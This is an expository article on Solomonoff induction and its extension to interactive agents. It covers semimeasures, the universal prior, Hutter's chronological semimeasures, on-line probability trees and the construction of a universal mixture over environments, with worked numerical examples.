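# Chronological semimeasures and universal priors over interactive environments

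## Universal sequence prediction and the exchange of actions and percepts

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It assigns a probability to every finite sequence of symbols, with higher probabilities for sequences that short computer programs can produce, and uses these probabilities to predict the next symbol. Ray Solomonoff proposed the theory in the 1960s, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. The theory assumes that predictions do not affect how the sequence continues, whereas an agent's actions affect what it later observes. Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's probabilities to agents in 2000, and other extensions followed. Some treat the agent's actions as inputs from outside the theory. Others treat them as more data to predict, or enlarge the set of hypotheses to include the agent itself. These choices lead to different guarantees about what an agent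 can learn, but all the extensions build on the same few definitions.

### Semimeasures and approximation from below

A finite binary string x is a row of 0s and 1s, such as 0110. The empty string is written ε, and x0 and x1 are x with a 0 or a 1 added at the end. A probability distribution over infinite binary sequences, or *measure*, can be written as a function μ on finite strings, where μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x. It satisfies μ(ε) = 1, because every sequence begins with the empty string, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), because either 0 or 1 must follow x. The uniform measure, which describes a fair coin, gives each string of length n the probability 2^−n.

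A *semimeasure* ν weakens both equations to inequalities:

ν(ε) ≤ 1 and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

Total probability can therefore decrease from one step to the next. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example. Let ν(ε) = 1, and let ν(x) = 2^−(n+1) for every other string x of length n. The strings 0 and 1 then get 1/4 each, which adds up to only half of the empty string's probability. No more is lost after this step; 00 and 01, for example, get 1/8 each, which adds up to the 1/4 of the string 0. The *semimeasure loss* at x is the difference ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1), which here is 1/2 at the empty string and zero everywhere else. One possible interpretation is that ν describes a device that has an even chance of never printing anything and otherwise prints fair coin tosses forever.

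The reason for accepting such functions is computability. A function f on strings is *lower semicomputable* if some program, given x, outputs rational numbers that never decrease and that converge to f(x). These outputs don't show how far they still are from f(x). If f is computable, a program can calculate f(x) to any requested precision, such as ten correct digits.

A typical lower semicomputable quantity is the probability that a machine prints a given string when its input consists of coin tosses. It can be approximated by running all finite inputs in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ to a total whenever an input of length ℓ produces the string, skipping any longer input that extends one already counted. The total increases toward this probability, but the procedure gives no upper estimate, because an input that has not yet produced the string may still do so later.

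Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents the step from computable measures to lower semicomputable semimeasures as an attempt to get round an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence by computing the predictor's two probabilities at each step and writing down a symbol to which it gives at most 1/2. The predictor never converges to the right forecasts on this sequence, so no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences. A weighted average of all computable measures does succeed on all of them, so it cannot be computable.

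This argument does not apply to the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures. A program can list all of them, and an average over the list is itself on the list. However, many of the listed semimeasures lose probability. These cannot be removed because, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, no algorithm can decide which programs compute proper measures.

### The universal prior M

Let ν1, ν2, ν3, … be a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and choose positive weights w1, w2, w3, … whose sum is at most 1 and which are themselves lower semicomputable. The *universal sequence prior* M is the weighted mixture

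M(x) = w1·ν1(x) + w2·ν2(x) + w3·ν3(x) + …

The weights 1/(i(i+1)) would work, but the more common choice is 2^−K(νi), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x. Programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights below 1. For a semimeasure ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that identifies ν in the list and so allows ν to be approximated from below. If μ is a computable measure, one can think of K(μ) as the length of the shortest program for μ. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

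The second definition of M uses a monotone Turing machine instead of a list. Such a machine reads its input from left to right and writes output symbols without ever erasing one. Let U be a universal monotone machine, meaning one that can imitate all the others, and let fair coin tosses supply its input. M(x) is then the probability that U's output begins with x. This equals the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all minimal programs p that make U's output begin with x, where ℓ(p) is the length of p and "minimal" means that no shorter beginning of p is enough. Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing more, so the probabilities of the one-symbol extensions of x add up to less than M(x).

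The machine and mixture definitions of M agree up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg (2017) explains in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* that every machine prior also exactly equals some universal mixture, and that every universal mixture comes from some universal machine. M therefore names a family of priors, with one member for each choice of machine or weights.

The probability of symbol a after x is M(a | x) = M(xa)/M(x). This ratio is harder to compute than M itself, because the approximations to the numerator and denominator both increase, so their quotient can rise or fall. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter contains a short proof that the predictions are not even lower semicomputable. If they were, an algorithm could write a run of 1s, approximating from below the probability of another 1, until this estimate passed 1/2. The estimate would eventually do so because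 M learns simple patterns. The algorithm would then write a 0 and repeat the process with a new run of 1s. This would generate a computable sequence on which M makes a bad forecast infinitely often, but no such sequence exists.

### Dominance and Solomonoff's bound

Dropping every term of the mixture except the one for ν gives M(x) ≥ w·ν(x), where w is the weight of ν. This means that M *dominates* ν. In general, a function f on strings dominates ν if there is a constant c > 0 such that f(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for every string x. The constant may depend on ν but not on x.

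Dominance limits how much worse M can predict than ν. We measure a predictor's loss at each step as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred, so confident mistakes are penalized most. M's total loss on a string x is then −log2 M(x). If ν has weight 2^−10, M's total loss can exceed ν's by at most 10 bits on every sequence, however long.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) includes a proof that some lower semicomputable semimeasures dominate all the others without being universal mixtures. For example, such a semimeasure can agree with the fair coin on all strings up to length 100, which no universal mixture can do because some of its components have already lost probability by then. Dominance is the property that provably makes the predictions reliable. Sterkenburg therefore concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds, though enthusiasts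 for the theory often credit its success to its preference for simple hypotheses.

Solomonoff's main theorem, from 1978, turns dominance into a statement about errors. Suppose that a computable measure μ generates the sequence x1 x2 x3 …, and write x<t for the symbols before step t. Then

Σt E[ (M(0 | x<t) − μ(0 | x<t))² ] ≤ ½·ln 2·K(μ) + O(1),

where the sum runs over all steps t = 1, 2, 3, … without end, E is the average over sequences that μ generates, and O(1) is a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine but not on μ. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, write the factor as ln √2, which is the same number, about 0.35. An infinite sum of squares can only be finite if the terms shrink towards zero, so M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with μ-probability 1. For a μ with a program of 1,000 bits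 the total is about 347, leaving the constant aside. The expected squared error can therefore exceed 0.01 at no more than about 34,700 steps, and nothing in the theorem restricts when these steps occur.

A sharper bound, without squares, holds when the sequence is computable. If a k-bit program produces the sequence, the differences 1 − M(xt | x<t), which measure how far M's probability for the actual next symbol falls below 1, sum to at most k·ln 2 + O(1).

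The constant is somewhat suspect because it depends on the choice of universal machine. Sterkenburg stresses that two universal machines can give the same sequence very different probabilities, and that many people regard this arbitrariness as a main difficulty of the theory. The theorem also assumes that the data come from a computable process that never stops.

A further limitation, more important for agents, is that K(μ) measures the complexity of the process behind the whole sequence, including parts that nobody wants to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate this with a classifier that sorts film files into black-and-white and colour. The task becomes sequence prediction if films and labels alternate. The rule for the labels is short, but μ must also describe how the films arise, and any realistic distribution over films may be extremely complex, if "realistic distribution" has a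 clear meaning at all. The bound can then be enormous.

### Agents, policies and environments

The record of an agent's life has the same alternating form, except that the agent chooses every other symbol. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, separates passive from active settings. In a passive setting, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella, the action does not change the weather, so the decision requires only a good forecast. In an active one, the action affects the outcome, as when a doctor's choice of treatment kills the patient or one bad move loses a game of chess. Hutter describes the analysis of active settings as far more involved.

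An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle t, the agent picks an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which usually consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The *history* is the alternating sequence of actions and percepts, a1 e1 a2 e2 …. In chess, an action is a move, and the percept is the opponent's reply and a reward, which might be 1 after a win and 0 otherwise.

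Hutter introduced this framework in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which describes the agent and environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape, and neither can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each machine also has a private work tape. If both machines are deterministic, they produce exactly one history.

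In general, both sides may act at random. A *policy* π gives the probability of the next action a_t after the history a1 e1 … a_{t−1} e_{t−1}. An *environment* ν gives the probability of the percept e_t after that history and the action a_t. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the two symmetrically. The probability of any history is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. An outside observer could therefore treat the history as an ordinary random sequence and predict it with M.

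An environment alone does not determine a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts, because it specifies how percepts depend on actions but gives no probabilities for the actions themselves. The notation tends to hide this. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the percept's probability as conditional on the history, but they acknowledge that this is an abuse of notation because the environment ν is not a distribution over actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), which analyses the agent that Hutter built on this framework, also cautions that an environment is not such a joint distribution. Simply adding the agent's policy would not help, since the agent needs the environment's responses to many possible actions before it can choose a policy.

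Situations of this kind also arise without an artificial agent. *On-line probability, complexity and randomness*, by Chernov, Shen and colleagues, describes a tournament in which a referee tosses a coin before each game to decide who starts. Let X_i be everything on record just before game i, such as the text of that day's newspaper, and let b_i be the result of the toss. If the referee is honest, any rule f for computing the toss from the newspaper is right with probability 1/2, and right in all N games with probability 2^−N. The toss may influence the game, and the next newspaper reports the game, so one may well be able to work out the toss from later newspapers. A rule that does this gives no reason to suspect the referee.

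Classical probability theory starts from a distribution that covers every event, at least when there are finitely many outcomes. The tournament has no such distribution. Each toss has probability 1/2 given everything before it, but nobody has a probability for the text of a newspaper. Multiplying the known probabilities does not produce a distribution either. With three possible newspapers and one toss, there are six possible records, each with the value 1/2. These values sum to 3, so they cannot be the probabilities of six exclusive outcomes.

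Chernov and colleagues define the *upper probability* of an event as the highest probability with which it can occur if a player chooses the newspapers, knowing everything that came before each choice. The event that the first toss matches a bit already printed in the first newspaper has upper probability 1/2. The event that the second newspaper prints the result of the first toss has upper probability 1, because the player has seen the toss and can copy it. The event that the second newspaper prints the wrong result also has upper probability 1, although the two events are mutually exclusive and their classical probabilities could not add up to more than 1.

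An agent's history has the same structure, with actions in place of newspapers and percepts in place of tosses. M assigns probabilities to whole strings, and Solomonoff's bound requires a measure μ that generates every symbol in them, but the environment supplies only the part of μ that concerns the percepts.

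## Treating actions as inputs: chronological semimeasures

Hutter's 2000 extension uses only this part and assigns no probabilities to actions. The agent supplies the actions from outside, and the theory gives the probabilities of the percepts for every action sequence the agent might supply. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and learns about it only from the screen. Something must cause the button presses, but a model of the game can leave out that cause.

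### Hutter's inequality

We write e1:t for the percepts e1, …, e_t and e<t for the percepts before round t, and likewise a1:t and a<t for the actions. Then ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t) is the probability that the environment returns the percepts e1:t when the agent takes the actions a1:t. The double bar separates the outputs from the inputs, and ν assigns probabilities only to the outputs.

Hutter obtains such a function from deterministic machines. Suppose the environment is one of several machines, each of which computes its percepts from the actions so far, and machine q has prior probability μ(q). The value ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t) is the sum of μ(q) over all machines q that output e1:t on input a1:t. The formula is the same whether the prior describes a truly random environment or our ignorance of which deterministic machine we face.

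For example, suppose the environment is one of two machines, each with probability 1/2. Machine A outputs 0 after every action. Machine B outputs 0 after action 0, but after action 1 it runs forever without any output. If the agent starts with action 0, the first percept is 0 with probability 1. If it starts with action 1, the first percept is 0 with probability 1/2, and otherwise there is no percept. The probabilities of all possible first percepts therefore sum to 1 after action 0 and to 1/2 after action 1.

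Neither total exceeds 1, and this holds in general. A machine can output e1:t on the input a1:t only if it has already output e<t on the input a<t. Whichever action a_t comes next, the machines that go on to output some percept e_t are a subset of the machines that agree with the history so far. Different actions may select different subsets, and so the sum over e_t can depend on a_t. However, all these subsets lie within one set of machines, and that set does not depend on a_t because its members only had to match the earlier rounds. Hutter's inequality expresses this:

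Σ ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t) ≤ ν(e<t ‖ a<t) for every action a_t,

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e_t. A *chronological semimeasure* is a function with non-negative values that satisfies this inequality for every history and whose value for the empty history, ν(ε), is at most 1. If both conditions hold with equality, no probability goes missing and the sum is the same for every action. If there is only one possible action, the inputs carry no information, and the definition reduces to that of an ordinary semimeasure on percepts.

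### Conditional and chronological

Much of the later literature uses a longer name, *lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasure*, or LSCCCS. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explicitly separates the "conditional" and "chronological" requirements. A *conditional* semimeasure takes a sequence of actions as input and returns a semimeasure on strings of percepts. It is *chronological* if adding or changing actions after round t does not change the probability of the percepts up to round t.

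*On the Computability of AIXI* states the same distinction for infinite sequences, where a conditional semimeasure receives the whole action sequence a1 a2 a3 … at once. The chronological condition requires any two action sequences with the same first t actions to give e1:t the same probability. We can then drop the later actions and write ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t). Hutter's notation builds in this condition because it has no place for later actions.

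Some conditional semimeasures are not chronological. One example is a function that makes every percept equal to the *next* action, so that e1 = a2, e2 = a3 and so on. It is a conditional semimeasure because it gives probability 1 to exactly one sequence of percepts for each complete sequence of actions. But the first percept depends on the second action, so it is not chronological. No environment could work this way, because an environment must return e1 before the agent chooses a2.

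Machines A and B satisfy the chronological condition, even though the total probability of the first percept depends on the action. An action may change the chance that any further percept arrives, but not the probability of percepts that have already arrived.

Despite their name, these functions are not conditional probabilities, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes. Conditional probabilities are ratios of joint probabilities, so they can violate the chronological condition even when everything happens in the right order. Suppose the first percept is a fair coin toss and the agent's policy is to repeat it as its second action. Under the joint distribution, the first percept is 1 with probability 1/2. Conditioning on the second action being 1 raises this probability to 1, because the action is evidence about the percept even though it did not cause it. A chronological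 semimeasure for the same environment gives the first percept probability 1/2 whatever the agent does afterwards.

This is apparently easy to get wrong, even within the theory. Wyeth and Hutter report that an alternative prior in Hutter's 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, is not a chronological semimeasure. They describe this result as unpublished. They say one can view the prior, when combined with one of the formulas for expected reward, as an attempt to update in advance on the actions the agent intends to take.

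### The copy environment

In the copy environment, actions and percepts are single bits, and each percept equals the action just before it. Wyeth and Hutter call it the simplest possible environment. In their version the percept consists only of a reward, so the agent earns 1 whenever it chooses action 1. The chronological semimeasure for this environment is

ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t) = 1 if e1:t = a1:t, and 0 otherwise.

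This satisfies Hutter's inequality with equality. After either action, one percept has probability 1 and the other has probability 0.

A history can also be written as one ordinary string, so that 0011 stands for action 0, percept 0, action 1, percept 1. Among the histories of t rounds, there are 2^t in which every percept equals its action. Each of these has the value 1 and the rest have the value 0, so the values add up to 2^t, which is already 2 after one round. The values of an ordinary semimeasure on strings of the same length add up to at most 1, so ν is not a semimeasure on histories.

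The excess comes entirely from the actions, which is easiest to see if we also assign values to histories that end with an action. Bauwens (2013) does this in *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits* for functions he calls *even semimeasures*. If the next bit is an action, both continuations keep the full value, P(x0) = P(x1) = P(x). If the next bit is a percept, the two continuations share the value, P(x0) + P(x1) ≤ P(x). In the copy environment, every action therefore doubles the total, and the percepts never reduce it.

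The excess disappears once a policy assigns probabilities to the actions. If the agent chooses each action by tossing a fair coin, a history of t rounds has probability 2^−t when every percept equals its action, and 0 otherwise. There are 2^t histories with matching percepts and actions, so the probabilities add up to 1, and the result is an ordinary measure on histories.

This product also satisfies Hutter's inequality, as does every ordinary semimeasure on histories. Adding an action to a history cannot increase a semimeasure's value, and the values for the percepts that may follow add up to no more than the value after the action. For this reason Wyeth and Hutter describe the chronological condition as the weaker of the two. But if we treated the product as an environment, its percept probabilities after either action would add up to only 1/2, as if the environment had an even chance of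 stopping in every round. To interpret a function's values, we therefore need to know whether they already include the probabilities of the actions.

### Combining a policy with an environment

The calculation for the coin-tossing policy works for any policy π and any environment ν. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats both as chronological semimeasures. The inputs are percepts for the "policy-like" kind and actions for the "environment-like" kind.

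Let π(a1:t ‖ e<t) be the product of the policy's probabilities for the first t actions, given the percepts in between. The probability P of a history is then

P(a1 e1 … a_t e_t) = π(a1:t ‖ e<t) · ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t).

If the history ends with the action a_t, the second factor is ν(e<t ‖ a<t) instead, because the percept e_t has not arrived yet.

P is a semimeasure because the total cannot increase when either an action or a percept is added. When an action is added, the environment's factor stays the same and the policy's probabilities for the next action add up to at most 1. When a percept is added, the policy's factor stays the same and Hutter's inequality bounds the total. The inequality must hold for each action separately, since a bound on the average over all actions would fail if the policy always chose the action with the largest sum.

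If a policy π and an environment ν are both lower semicomputable, then so is the semimeasure P they produce on histories. Programs can approximate π and ν from below, and we can multiply these approximations to approximate P from below.

### One-step probabilities

An environment also breaks up into single steps. Let h be the history before round t, and define the one-step probability of the percept e_t as

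ν(e_t | h a_t) = ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t) / ν(e<t ‖ a<t).

By Hutter's inequality, these one-step probabilities sum to at most 1 over all percepts e_t, for each action a_t. When we multiply them over rounds 1 to t, each numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t) divided by ν(ε), which is usually 1. If the environment assigns a history probability 0, the ratio is undefined, but we can choose any numbers for the steps that follow because the product is already 0.

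Conversely, we can start from a table with one row for each pair of a history and a next action. Each row lists non-negative numbers for the possible percepts, and the numbers in a row add up to at most 1. Multiplying the entries for each successive percept gives a chronological semimeasure. For example, a noisy version of the copy environment returns the agent's action with probability 0.9 and the opposite bit with probability 0.1. If the agent takes action 0 twice, the percepts 0 and then 1 have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

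Wyeth and Hutter convert between environments and semimeasures on histories. To turn an environment into a semimeasure, they add a policy that chooses each action with equal probability. To turn a semimeasure that is positive on all histories into an environment, they keep its one-step probabilities for percepts and discard those for actions.

The correspondence becomes doubtful if everything must be lower semicomputable. Adding the policy only requires multiplication, but extracting the one-step probabilities requires division, which causes the same difficulty as it does for M's predictions. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that the environment extracted from a lower semicomputable semimeasure may fail to be lower semicomputable, though they found it hard to construct a clean example. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) avoids the division by starting from one-step rules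 that are themselves lower semicomputable. Ortega acknowledges that the resulting class is strictly smaller than the class of all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

Ortega also gives a causal reason for leaving out the action probabilities. Each of his hypotheses predicts both actions and percepts, so the probability it assigns to a history is a product of action factors and percept factors. When the agent imposes its own actions, the rules of causal inference replace each action factor by 1, which leaves the product of one-step percept probabilities described above.

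This affects how the agent learns. Suppose two hypotheses have a weight of 0.5 each and agree about all percepts, but the first gives action 1 a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. If the agent takes action 1 and treats this as evidence, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9. Under Ortega's rule, both weights stay at 0.5. The argument for the rule is that an agent learns nothing about how the world responds from its own choice. This is plausible as long as nothing hidden influences both the choice and the percepts. Ortega does treat as evidence the actions of a demonstrator whom the agent only watches, because they may reflect information that the agent lacks.

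### On-line probability trees

Chernov and colleagues reached the same object in 2008 from the theory of randomness, without citing Hutter. They wanted to define randomness for a tournament referee's coin tosses b1, b2, … when the newspapers that appear between them, X1, X2, …, have no probabilities.

The possibilities form a tree. The root has one branch for each possible text X1, each of these has two branches for the toss b1, each of those has a branch for every possible X2, and so on. The two branches for each toss carry probabilities that add up to 1, but the branches for the texts carry none. The value of a point is the product of the probabilities on the path to it, so a text leaves the value unchanged, while a toss splits it between the two branches.

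This is an *on-line probability distribution*. An *on-line semimeasure* allows some of the value to disappear at each toss. If we replace texts with actions and tosses with percepts, we get a chronological semimeasure. The remaining differences are minor. The root must have the value 1, and the basic version has only two possible percepts. Bauwens and Kuznetsov state this correspondence explicitly and point out that Hutter's AIXI uses such a function to model its environment. The vocabulary can be confusing, because Chernov and colleagues use "environment" for whatever chooses the texts, which corresponds to the agent in Hutter's framework.

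Every lower semicomputable on-line semimeasure describes some machine that tosses coins internally. The machine reads X1, may output b1, and receives X2 only after outputting b1. It may run forever at any stage, in which case the probability of the missing output is lost. Chernov and colleagues prove this correspondence and show that a largest such semimeasure exists, up to a constant factor.

The order of events matters here, as it does in the distinction between conditional and chronological semimeasures. Suppose that the tosses are fair and that each newspaper prints the result of the previous toss. The tosses are then *on-line random*, because the newspapers published so far don't help anyone predict the next toss, although someone who had the complete series in advance could read off every result. If each newspaper instead prints the result of the next toss, the tosses are not on-line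 random, even if the sequence of tosses alone would pass every test of randomness.

We recover ordinary probability by fixing a rule for the inputs. If each text is a computable function of everything before it, on-line randomness coincides with standard randomness for the resulting measure on tosses. Fixing a deterministic policy likewise recovers ordinary probability for an agent's percepts.

### Upper probability

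Without such a rule, an event usually has no single probability. In the noisy copy environment, the first percept is 1 with probability 0.9 if the agent takes action 1, and with probability 0.1 if it takes action 0. A policy that chooses at random can produce any probability in between. The event's upper probability, the maximum over all policies, is therefore 0.9.

Because these strategies can react to earlier percepts, they sometimes do better than any fixed sequence of actions. Consider the event that exactly one of the first two percepts is 1. If the agent commits to action 1 followed by action 0, the event occurs when both percepts match their actions or when neither does. Its probability is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and no other fixed pair of actions does better. If the agent instead waits for the first percept and takes the opposite bit as its second action, the event occurs whenever the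 second percept matches that action, which has probability 0.9.

Chernov and colleagues compute upper probabilities backward from the ends of the tree. An endpoint has value 1 if the event has occurred and 0 if it hasn't. If a toss comes next, a point's value is the average of the values that follow, weighted by their probabilities. If an input comes next, it is the maximum of those values. The value of the root is the upper probability of the event.

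When Hutter's agent knows the environment, it plans by the same calculation, working back from the last round, averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end when the event has occurred and 0 otherwise, its maximum expected reward is the upper probability of the event.

Chernov and colleagues prove that two other definitions of the upper probability give the same number, at least for finite trees. The first is the event's maximum probability over all ordinary probability distributions that agree with the given probabilities for the tosses. This allows random strategies, but they can't beat the best deterministic one, because a random strategy's success rate is an average over deterministic ones. The second is the smallest starting capital with which a gambler betting on the tosses at fair odds can guarantee having at least 1 whenever the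 event occurs. In the example with exactly one percept equal to 1, a capital of 0.9 is enough.

Upper probability also explains why the values in the copy environment sum to 2^t. The value ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t) is the upper probability of the corresponding history, because an agent maximizes the probability of that history by taking its actions. An agent can obtain any of the 2^t matching histories with certainty, so each has upper probability 1. These values can sum to more than 1 because each history requires a different strategy. The upper probability that at least one of several events occurs is still at most the sum of their upper probabilities.

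We can also use upper probabilities to test a hypothesis about an environment without knowing how the agent chooses its actions. Chernov and colleagues propose ignoring events whose upper probability is very small, and reconsidering the assumed probabilities if such an event happens. In the noisy copy environment, the probability that the first ten percepts all differ from their actions is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, under every strategy. If this happened, we would have good reason to reject the hypothesis.

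## Constructing the universal mixture over environments

An agent that does not know its environment needs a prior over the environments it might face. The universal chronological mixture ξ, the counterpart of M, is a weighted average of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. To approximate this average, we need a program that lists these semimeasures. No algorithm can decide whether a given program approximates a chronological semimeasure. A program's values may satisfy Hutter's inequality for a million steps and violate it at the next. Hutter therefore lists every program and trims those whose values grow too large.

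### Trimming a program's values

We start by listing all programs that take a history and a stage number and, if they halt, print a non-negative rational number. Some run forever, and some print numbers that decrease from one stage to the next. To approximate from below anyway, we run each program for t steps on the given history and each stage number up to t. We let f_t(e1:n ‖ a1:n) be the largest number it has printed, or 0 if it has printed none. This value starts at 0 and never decreases as t grows. Every lower semicomputable function is the limit of f_t for some program on the list, but so are many functions that violate Hutter's inequality.

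Trimming replaces f_t with a function g_t that satisfies the inequality at every stage. For the empty history, g_t(ε) is the largest of the values f_0(ε), …, f_t(ε) that does not exceed 1. For longer histories, the rule works forward one round at a time:

g_t(e1:n ‖ a1:n) = f_i(e1:n ‖ a1:n),

where i is the latest stage up to t that satisfies

Σ f_i(e1:n ‖ a1:n) ≤ g_t(e<n ‖ a<n).

The sum runs over all possible percepts e_n, with the action a_n fixed. The right-hand side is the trimmed value of the history one round earlier, called the *parent value*. The rule accepts an update only if the percept values for that action sum to at most the parent value. Otherwise it keeps the values from the latest stage that met this condition. Such a stage always exists because all values are 0 at stage 0. If there are infinitely many possible percepts, Hutter numbers them and leaves out percept k until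 the stage number exceeds k, so that every sum has finitely many terms.

For example, suppose there are two actions and two percepts, and the empty history already has the value 1. A program gives the following values for the first round:

| Stage | Percepts 0 and 1 after action 0 | Sum | Percepts 0 and 1 after action 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.0 |

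The rule accepts both pairs at stage 1. At stage 2, the sum for action 0 exceeds 1, so the rule rejects the update and keeps the values 0.5 and 0.4. It does not raise 0.5 to 0.6, although 0.6 + 0.4 does not exceed 1. It will also reject all later updates for this action, because the program's values never decrease and the parent value cannot rise above 1.

Action 1 is unaffected, since its values at stage 2, 0.3 and 0.7, sum to exactly 1 and the rule accepts both. The parent value bounds the sum for each action separately, so the four accepted values can add up to 1.9. In an ordinary semimeasure on histories, all four together could add up to at most 1.

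In later rounds, a refusal may be temporary. Suppose the agent takes action 1, receives percept 1 and takes action 1 again, and that from stage 1 on the program assigns the values 0.4 and 0.25 to the two possible next percepts. At stage 1, the rule refuses these values because their sum, 0.65, exceeds the parent value of 0.6. At stage 2, the parent value rises to 0.7 and the rule accepts them.

Each g_t is computable because it requires only finitely many additions and comparisons. g_t never decreases as t grows, because a higher parent value can only allow later stages. The limit is therefore a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure, whatever program we started from.

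### Why valid environments survive

The trimmed list must also contain every lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure. This is not obvious, because trimming can change a valid function if the percept values converge faster than the parent value.

Take an environment that ignores the agent's actions and returns fair coin tosses. Suppose a program approximates the value of the empty history by 1 − 1/t at stage t and gives each of the two first percepts its exact value of 1/2 from stage 1 on. The percept values sum to 1, which exceeds 1 − 1/t at every stage, so the trimming rule never accepts them. All histories of one round or more therefore keep the value 0, even though the program approximates a valid environment.

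Hutter avoids this by slowing down all approximations. At stage t, he takes the largest value from the earlier stages and multiplies it by (1 − 1/t). The new values converge to the same limits but stay strictly below any positive limit. In the coin example, the two percept values at stage 10 become 0.45 each and add to 0.9. The value of the empty history at stage t becomes (1 − 1/t)(1 − 1/(t−1)), or (t − 2)/t. This reaches 0.9 at stage 20, when the rule accepts the percept values from stage 10. In general, the rule accepts the values from stage i at stage 2i, so the trimmed values still converge to 1/2.

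The proof for an arbitrary lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure ν works in the same way, by induction on the number of rounds. Suppose the trimmed parent value converges to ν(e<n ‖ a<n). At any stage i, the slowed percept values for the action a_n add up to less than the sum of their limits, unless all of them are 0. The sum of the limits is at most ν(e<n ‖ a<n), because ν satisfies Hutter's inequality. The parent value therefore eventually exceeds the sum from stage i, and the rule then accepts the values from that stage. The trimmed values can't exceed their limits, because each is one of the program's own values. Since the argument holds for every i, they converge to ν.

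The list contains all programs, so for each ν it includes one with the factor (1 − 1/t) built in. Every valid environment therefore appears on the trimmed list at least once, even if trimming alters some of the programs that approximate it.

We need the factor only because the rule compares one approximation with another. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) uses a similar rule for functions P(x|y) whose values must sum to at most 1 over x for each y. That rule compares the sum with the constant 1, so a valid function always passes the test and the rule leaves it unchanged.

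### Weights and dominance

The universal mixture is

ξ(e1:t ‖ a1:t) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t),

where the sum runs over all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures ν. The weights have the same form as in M, so they add up to at most 1. We can approximate them from below, since K(ν) can only go down as we find shorter programs. At stage t, we add up the first t terms of the mixture, using the current approximations to the weights and to the semimeasures. The result converges to ξ from below. The mixture also satisfies Hutter's inequality for every action, because each of its terms does. Therefore ξ is itself a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure and appears on the list.

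The trimmed list contains many duplicates, and no algorithm can remove them, because that would require deciding whether two programs converge to the same function. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore gives ν the sum of the weights 2^−K(i) over all positions i at which it occurs. Wyeth and Hutter also allow the simpler weights 1/(i(i+1)), which depend on an environment's position in the list instead of its complexity.

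As with M, keeping only the term for ν gives dominance:

ξ(e1:t ‖ a1:t) ≥ 2^−K(ν) · ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t).

The same constant holds for all percepts, all actions and any number of rounds. Bounds on how well ξ predicts percepts start from this inequality.

Suppose the copy environment has a complexity of 20 bits. Then ξ gives at least 2^−20 to every history, of any length, in which the percepts match the actions. After 21 rounds, the values of these histories add up to at least 2, so ξ, like the copy environment, is not an ordinary semimeasure on histories.

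As with M, a different choice of universal machine or weights changes ξ by at most a constant factor.

### Random programs that answer actions

The second definition of ξ uses programs directly, as the machine definition of M does. It requires a universal *chronological machine*, which reads actions one at a time and must output the percept e_t before it reads a_{t+1}. Hutter defines

ξ(e1:t ‖ a1:t) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q),

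where the sum runs over all minimal programs q that answer the actions a1:t with the percepts e1:t. If coin tosses supply the program, this is the probability that the machine gives those answers. For M, the sum includes programs that go on to print more than the string x. Here a program outputs exactly t percepts, because it needs another action before it can continue.

In a mixture of just three programs, a 3-bit program copies the action, a 4-bit program always outputs 0, and a 5-bit program outputs the opposite of the action. If the first action is 0, percept 0 has weight 2^−3 + 2^−4 = 0.1875, and percept 1 has weight 2^−5, or about 0.031. If the first action is 1, percept 1 has weight 2^−3 = 0.125 from the copying program, and percept 0 has weight 2^−4 + 2^−5, or about 0.094.

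According to *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), weighting deterministic environment programs by 2^−length gives the same prior as a weighted average over all lower semicomputable random environments. An agent therefore acts exactly the same whether it believes its environment is one of these programs or one of these random environments, so assuming a deterministic environment is less restrictive than it may seem.

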